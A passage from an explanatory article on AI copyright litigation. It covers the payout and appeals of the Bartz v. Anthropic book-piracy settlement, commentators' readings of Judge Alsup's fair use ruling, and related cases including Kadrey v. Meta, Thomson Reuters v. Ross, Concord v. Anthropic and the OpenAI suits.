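A larger group, including authors with unregistered books, wanted the judge to add their books to the list. She answered that the settlement did not affect them because books not on the list were outside the class, so their owners had given up nothing. This is correct but little comfort, because without timely registration an author generally can't get statutory damages and would have to prove an actual loss, which may be small and would rarely justify a lawsuit. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final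 Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, who the judge held had no standing to object.

Class members showed little resistance. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, while 350 valid opt-outs covered only 1,802. Writer Beware cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10%. That average is not quite comparable to the 91.3%, because a book counted as claimed if any one of its owners filed, and publishers could claim thousands at once.

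The lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, then reduced their request to 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín used a different method of calculation and awarded them about $101.6 million, or 6.8%. She also cut the payments for the three class representatives from the requested $50,000 each to $15,000. The representatives were Graeber and the companies to which Bartz and Johnson had transferred their rights. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that these awards left about $3,127 for each claimed work.

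### Did the money arrive?

Three notices of appeal filed in August made a long delay possible. Law firms outside the lead counsel team filed two of them, objecting to the fee ruling. A class member filed the third, objecting to the size of the awards and the exclusion of unregistered books.

Payments began in late November all the same. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website had announced a first round for the week of 23 November, worth about 70% of each award. Faisal puts the amount at $2,203.56 per work and cites a Verge report that Milan had received her money by 26 November. Wizards of the Coast told The Seattle Times that it would pass on its share, about $1.2 million for some 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books, to the writers. Bloomsbury has since announced that it received a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million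 First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). Half-shares on all its listed titles would have brought in more than $15 million, so many were presumably still unpaid.

The remaining 30% depends on Anthropic's last instalment of $450 million, which was due by September 2027 or within 30 days of a large enough fundraising. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) and Faisal both reported that the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 brought the date forward to about 19 December.

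Some owners will wait longer for payment because they disagree about their shares. Such disputes have been more common than Alsup predicted when he certified the class. He expected authors and publishers to disagree only "in the rarest of instances", because they are in business together. In September Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) described widespread errors in the claims process, with publishers claiming shares that belonged to authors. The administrator doubled the time for disputing a claim to 60 days. Books still in dispute missed the first round of payments, and a court-appointed special master will decide the cases that the owners can't resolve.

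### Does the settlement set a precedent?

The settlement did not set a legal precedent, although Nelson told Todd that it "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners". A settlement is a contract between the parties, and no other court has to follow it. Judge Alsup's rulings don't bind other judges either, although they may find them persuasive. The settlement arguably prevented a precedent, because it ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could give a binding answer on whether a later fair use excuses a pirated download.

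The settlement also doesn't require AI companies to pay for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a second-hand copy of a book, scan it and train on it without paying the author. Nelson was more accurate later in the same interview, when he called the settlement "a proof of concept for other pending cases". It showed that lawyers could use a pirate library's catalogue to compile a list of class members, and that a well-funded AI company would pay about $3,000 a book to avoid a jury trial.

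It is less clear how much that deters anyone. The sum was nearly a third of Anthropic's expected annual revenue in September 2025, but it is less than 2% of the company's $81.3 billion public offering. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), Graeber said he was proud the authors had got "a meaningful number" out of Anthropic, but he hesitated to call the result an outright win.

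### Where has the acquisition claim gone since?

Geman told Todd in October 2025 that her firm and Nelson's were continuing to litigate against OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Databricks. In the OpenAI litigation, where Nelson is also a lead counsel, the authors now treat downloading pirated books as a claim separate from training.

Other authors made similar accusations within weeks of Alsup's ruling. Kai Bird, Jia Tolentino and several others sued Microsoft the day after the ruling, alleging that the company had trained a model on pirated books. Their complaint must have been largely finished by then, which suggests that the idea was already spreading rather than that Alsup inspired it. Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple over its alleged use of Books3 on 5 September 2025, the day the terms of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement became public.

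Lieff Cabraser has extended the argument in a case against Meta. People who download files with BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that Anthropic used for LibGen and PiLiMi, often upload pieces of those files to other users while downloading. Geman said the firm would argue that a company that torrents books can also be spreading copies to others. This could be harder to defend than downloading, because uploading part of a book to someone else does nothing to train a model. The authors' lawyers had also listed uploading among their expert topics for the Anthropic trial.

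Five publishers have also sued Meta over its Llama models, and another group has sued Google over Gemini, according to The Next Web. Anthropic still faces claims from copyright owners who stayed out of the settlement. Writer Beware reported in July 2026 that 100 authors and publishers who had opted out had filed a group of lawsuits. Martínez-Olguín let two of them, Laura Esquivel and Jordi Castells, leave the class after the deadline. In the week the first payments went out, another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

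## How have commentators and other courts read the split decision?

Early news reports mostly treated Alsup's ruling as good news for AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) called it a win for the industry, and Fortune (2025) covered the training decision first and the piracy trial second. Lawyers and trade groups soon disagreed about whether the ruling on training or the ruling on piracy mattered more. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district took a different view of both the pirated books and the harm to authors' sales.

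### A win for AI developers

Anthropic said it was pleased that the court had found its training transformative. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, also welcomed the ruling. This reading makes commercial sense because a rich company can avoid future piracy claims by buying its books, as Anthropic had already begun to do. Negotiating a licence with every author would be far harder, and Alsup had said that the law doesn't require it.

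The ruling does not bind other judges, and it did not involve infringing output. Law professor and blogger Edward Lee agrees that Anthropic's training was fair use, but his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025) warns that training might not be fair use if a model routinely repeats the texts it learned from.

The industry also regards the question as open. In November 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, was still arguing that training is fair use. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) calls the pending suits against OpenAI the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question.

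### Right on piracy, wrong on training

The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, was relieved by the piracy ruling but wrote in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that it had "no doubt" an appeals court would reverse the rest. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took much the same view in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*.

Both groups say Alsup misread *Warhol*, the 2023 Supreme Court decision. In their reading, a use can be more or less transformative, and a judge must weigh how transformative it is against how commercial it is and against the other three factors. They say Alsup found training transformative and then treated that finding as settling the rest of the analysis. The Copyright Alliance adds that he ignored Anthropic's commercial purpose and that a use can't be transformative if it ultimately serves the same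 purpose as the original.

The complaint about commerciality seems fair. The argument about purpose is harder to assess because it depends on how broadly a judge describes the purpose. If Claude's purpose is to give people text to read, it resembles a book's. Lee describes the purpose as developing a technology that can also translate, do research and give medical advice, which are not things people buy novels for. The groups rely on *Warhol*, but Alsup used the same decision to separate the library from the training, and they were happy with that result.

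The Copyright Alliance also objects to Alsup's comparison of the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. It says most people don't read novels in order to write them, and no reader can memorise and reproduce text at a computer's speed. Alsup's defenders can answer that he needed the comparison only for the narrow point that copyright gives authors no control over what others learn from their books. The comparison is a much weaker answer to concerns about the scale of the competition.

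On market harm, the Copyright Alliance complains that Alsup gave the subject one page, about 3% of the order. The Authors Guild says he ignored a licensing market that already exists. Anthropic made the usual reply, that this argument is circular. That reply may be weaker in New York, because the appeals court there counted lost licence fees as harm in *Texaco*, where publishers already had a workable system for selling the licences. The comparison with *Texaco* becomes stronger as more AI companies sign licensing deals.

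The Authors Guild also attacks the scanning ruling, citing two decisions in which one appeals court ruled against ReDigi, a marketplace for second-hand music files, and the Internet Archive, which lent scanned books to the public. The Guild says these cases establish that changing a work's format is not transformative. They pose a problem for Alsup's ruling, but both defendants passed copies on to other people, whereas Anthropic kept its scans in-house.

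Both groups also complain that Alsup ruled before the lawyers had finished gathering evidence. This probably mattered less than they suggest. Alsup had already assumed an explosion of competing books, so more evidence of it would not have helped. On the pirated library, the gaps in the evidence hurt Anthropic.

### A bigger win for authors than the headlines said

Lee was among the first to argue that the authors had come out ahead. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), on Lee's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, called the order "a major win for the plaintiffs" because of the finding on pirated books, even though they had lost on training. The $1.5 billion settlement supported this view within three months.

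Only some of the authors whose books Anthropic had pirated won, and the ruling offers little to anyone who wants a continuing income from AI. Lee's Senate testimony makes clear that Lee agrees with Alsup's ruling on training and does not mean this as a complaint.

### Did the piracy and class rulings go too far?

In that testimony, Lee criticised Alsup's remark that pirating an available book is "irredeemably" infringing no matter what the copier does with it. Nothing in the text of Section 107 requires a fair user to start from a lawful copy. Congress wrote that condition into other exceptions, such as the one that lets people resell books they own, so Lee infers that Congress deliberately left it out of fair use.

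Lee also points to *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, a 1985 case in which a magazine printed passages from a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine, but it weighed the theft with other considerations rather than treating it as decisive. The Copyright Office similarly recommended in a 2025 report that the use of pirated copies count against fair use without being decisive by itself.

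This is a good argument against a blanket rule, but Alsup's remark was somewhat narrower. It covered only books that the copier could have got lawfully, and it rests on the ordinary rule that the copier has to prove fair use. The Copyright Alliance reads too much into the remark when it concludes that taking training material from shadow libraries is "unequivocally not fair use", since the remark was not Alsup's holding.

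Other critics were more worried about the class certification. In August 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Authors Alliance, Public Knowledge and two library associations in a brief supporting Anthropic's petition to the Ninth Circuit. They argued that Alsup had certified the class without finding out enough about who was in it. Some authors have died and some publishers have closed, the rights to a single academic book may be split among many people, and authors and publishers do not always want the same thing from AI companies. The groups also feared that such a large claim would force a settlement before an appeals court could rule on questions that affect millions of authors.

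The groups were right about the settlement, which came within weeks. The evidence on the class is mixed. Owners claimed more than 90% of the listed works, which suggests that the lawyers could find most of the owners. But authors and publishers later quarreled over shares, much as the groups had predicted.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June 2025. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama language models, which it had trained partly on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria denied the authors' motion for partial summary judgment and granted Meta's, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) records.

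Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative, but he did not compare it to a person reading. He described how a model takes a passage, removes a word, predicts it and adjusts based on whether the prediction was right, then repeats this billions or trillions of times. People don't read books that way, and Meta was building a tool to generate all kinds of text, not educating one reader.

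| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| How should a court treat pirate downloads? | As a separate use, if they build a permanent library | As a step towards training |
| Does market dilution count as harm? | No | Yes, if the authors can prove it |
| Do lost fees for training licences count? | No | No |
| Who won? | Anthropic on training and scanning; pirated library sent to trial | Meta |

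Chhabria judged Meta's downloading of the books in light of its purpose, which was training. Anthropic had asked Alsup to do much the same. Under this approach, piracy could still count against a company if its downloads had helped keep the pirate libraries going. Nath had tried a similar argument at the *Bartz* hearing. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs discussed the libraries at length but did not produce evidence that Meta's downloads had helped sustain them.

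Some of this disagreement comes from the facts. Anthropic had kept books that it decided not to train on, which made it easy for Alsup to find a purpose other than training. A judge could follow both decisions by asking whether a company downloaded books only to train models or also to build a library. But a judge could not follow *Kadrey* and also adopt Alsup's broader remark about piracy, because under that remark even a download used immediately for training would infringe.

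Chhabria and Alsup disagree more sharply about market dilution. Chhabria accepted the theory, reasoning that competition from AI-generated works could reduce human writers' sales and so give them less reason to write. He expected little-known writers of genre fiction to suffer more than famous authors. He thought that, under this theory, training without permission would be illegal in most cases. He called Alsup's comparison to teaching schoolchildren to write an "inapt analogy", saying that such teaching is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate "countless competing works".

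Meta won anyway, because the plaintiffs had barely argued dilution. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce their books and that they had lost licence fees. Neither side's expert had got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed for the purpose, and Chhabria rejected the licence fee argument as circular. Meta's expert analysis found no effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, and the plaintiffs had nothing comparable on dilution. Since the use was highly transformative, Chhabria said they needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had not come close.

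He said plainly that his ruling was narrow. In his view the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", and because the case was not a class action, the ruling affected only those thirteen authors. He also left open the separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books.

Lee thinks dilution is as mistaken as Alsup's remark about piracy, because it has no basis in the Copyright Act or earlier cases and would penalise works that do not infringe. But the Act tells judges to consider a use's effect on the market for the original, and does not say that the harm must come from a copy. Proof is the harder problem, because an author would have to show that AI-written books reduced sales and that training on copyrighted books, rather than everything else in the data, made the difference.

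Authors who sue now will want courts to follow Alsup on the downloads and Chhabria on the market, and AI companies will want the reverse.

### The first appeals ruling on AI training

The Third Circuit became the first appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. It upheld the 2025 ruling that Alsup had distinguished in his order. The case did not concern generative AI, and no US appeals court has yet ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use.

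Ross Intelligence was a start-up whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters research service, puts short summaries called headnotes above each opinion. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), explained that a contractor prepared about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and Ross trained its program on the memos. The appeal concerned 2,243 headnotes.

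Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court accepted this was arguably a slight difference but looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had also advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

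The court also rejected the argument that Ross had needed the headnotes, saying that Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions and that "ease is not a justification for copying". In a footnote, the court described Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials and said that these counted against the company, to whatever extent good faith matters.

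Reactions were divided. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, thinks the reasoning threatens companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the decision a disservice to fair use and accuses the court of misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

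The facts limit the decision's reach. Before the argument in June, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were less creative than the works in the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI suits, and that Ross competed more directly with the headnotes' owner. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Still, lawyers expect other litigants to test the decision's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

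The decision could both hurt and help Anthropic. Copyright owners can now say that an appeals court looked past the technical step of training to the finished product. If a judge decides that a language model's ultimate purpose is to supply competing text, Alsup's finding that training is transformative looks weaker. But Anthropic also wanted its downloads judged by their ultimate purpose, and a court that took this approach might treat them as part of the training, as Chhabria did. The line about ease would then be a problem for Anthropic, which had turned to pirated books to avoid the "slog" of getting them lawfully.

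The court did not need to rule on dilution because Ross was building a direct substitute. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief with the Writers Guild of America West and others, had urged the court to recognise dilution as a harm and argued that both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* misapplied *Warhol*.

### The song lyrics case

The next ruling on Anthropic's own training may come from Judge Eumi Lee, who sits in the same federal district as Alsup and Chhabria. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers asked for summary judgment on 499 songs in March 2026, arguing that Anthropic infringed both by training Claude on the lyrics and through Claude's output.

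The claim about output makes this a harder case for Anthropic than *Bartz*, where Alsup stressed that no infringing text reached users. In its own motion, filed in April, Anthropic argued that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, were responsible for any lyrics Claude produced, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

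Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) listed a 15 July hearing, but Judge Lee heard the arguments in October. At a daylong hearing on 21 October, she appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Alsup had voiced a similar frustration about the library copies. No decision on the motions has been reported so far.

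On 4 November, a federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and Dario Amodei over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* noted that the publishers could amend their complaint. These claims appear to belong to a separate suit, so the dismissal does not answer the fair use question in the 499-song case.

### The OpenAI litigation

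Judge Sidney Stein in New York has the largest group of generative AI cases, including the one Nelson helps to lead. The defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, cited both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* in asking for summary judgment. In an October brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that they were wrong to rely on those rulings. It said that a robust market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. Stein must follow the New York appeals court's precedents, which include *Texaco* and the Google Books decision, so he could plausibly depart from Alsup's ruling in either direction.

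Other judges have similar motions before them. In February, *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed final briefs due on 30 October in a case about the Mosaic language models and on 23 November in one against Nvidia. It cautioned that most of these schedules had already been delayed at least once. American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work when Williams (2026) surveyed the cases on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.
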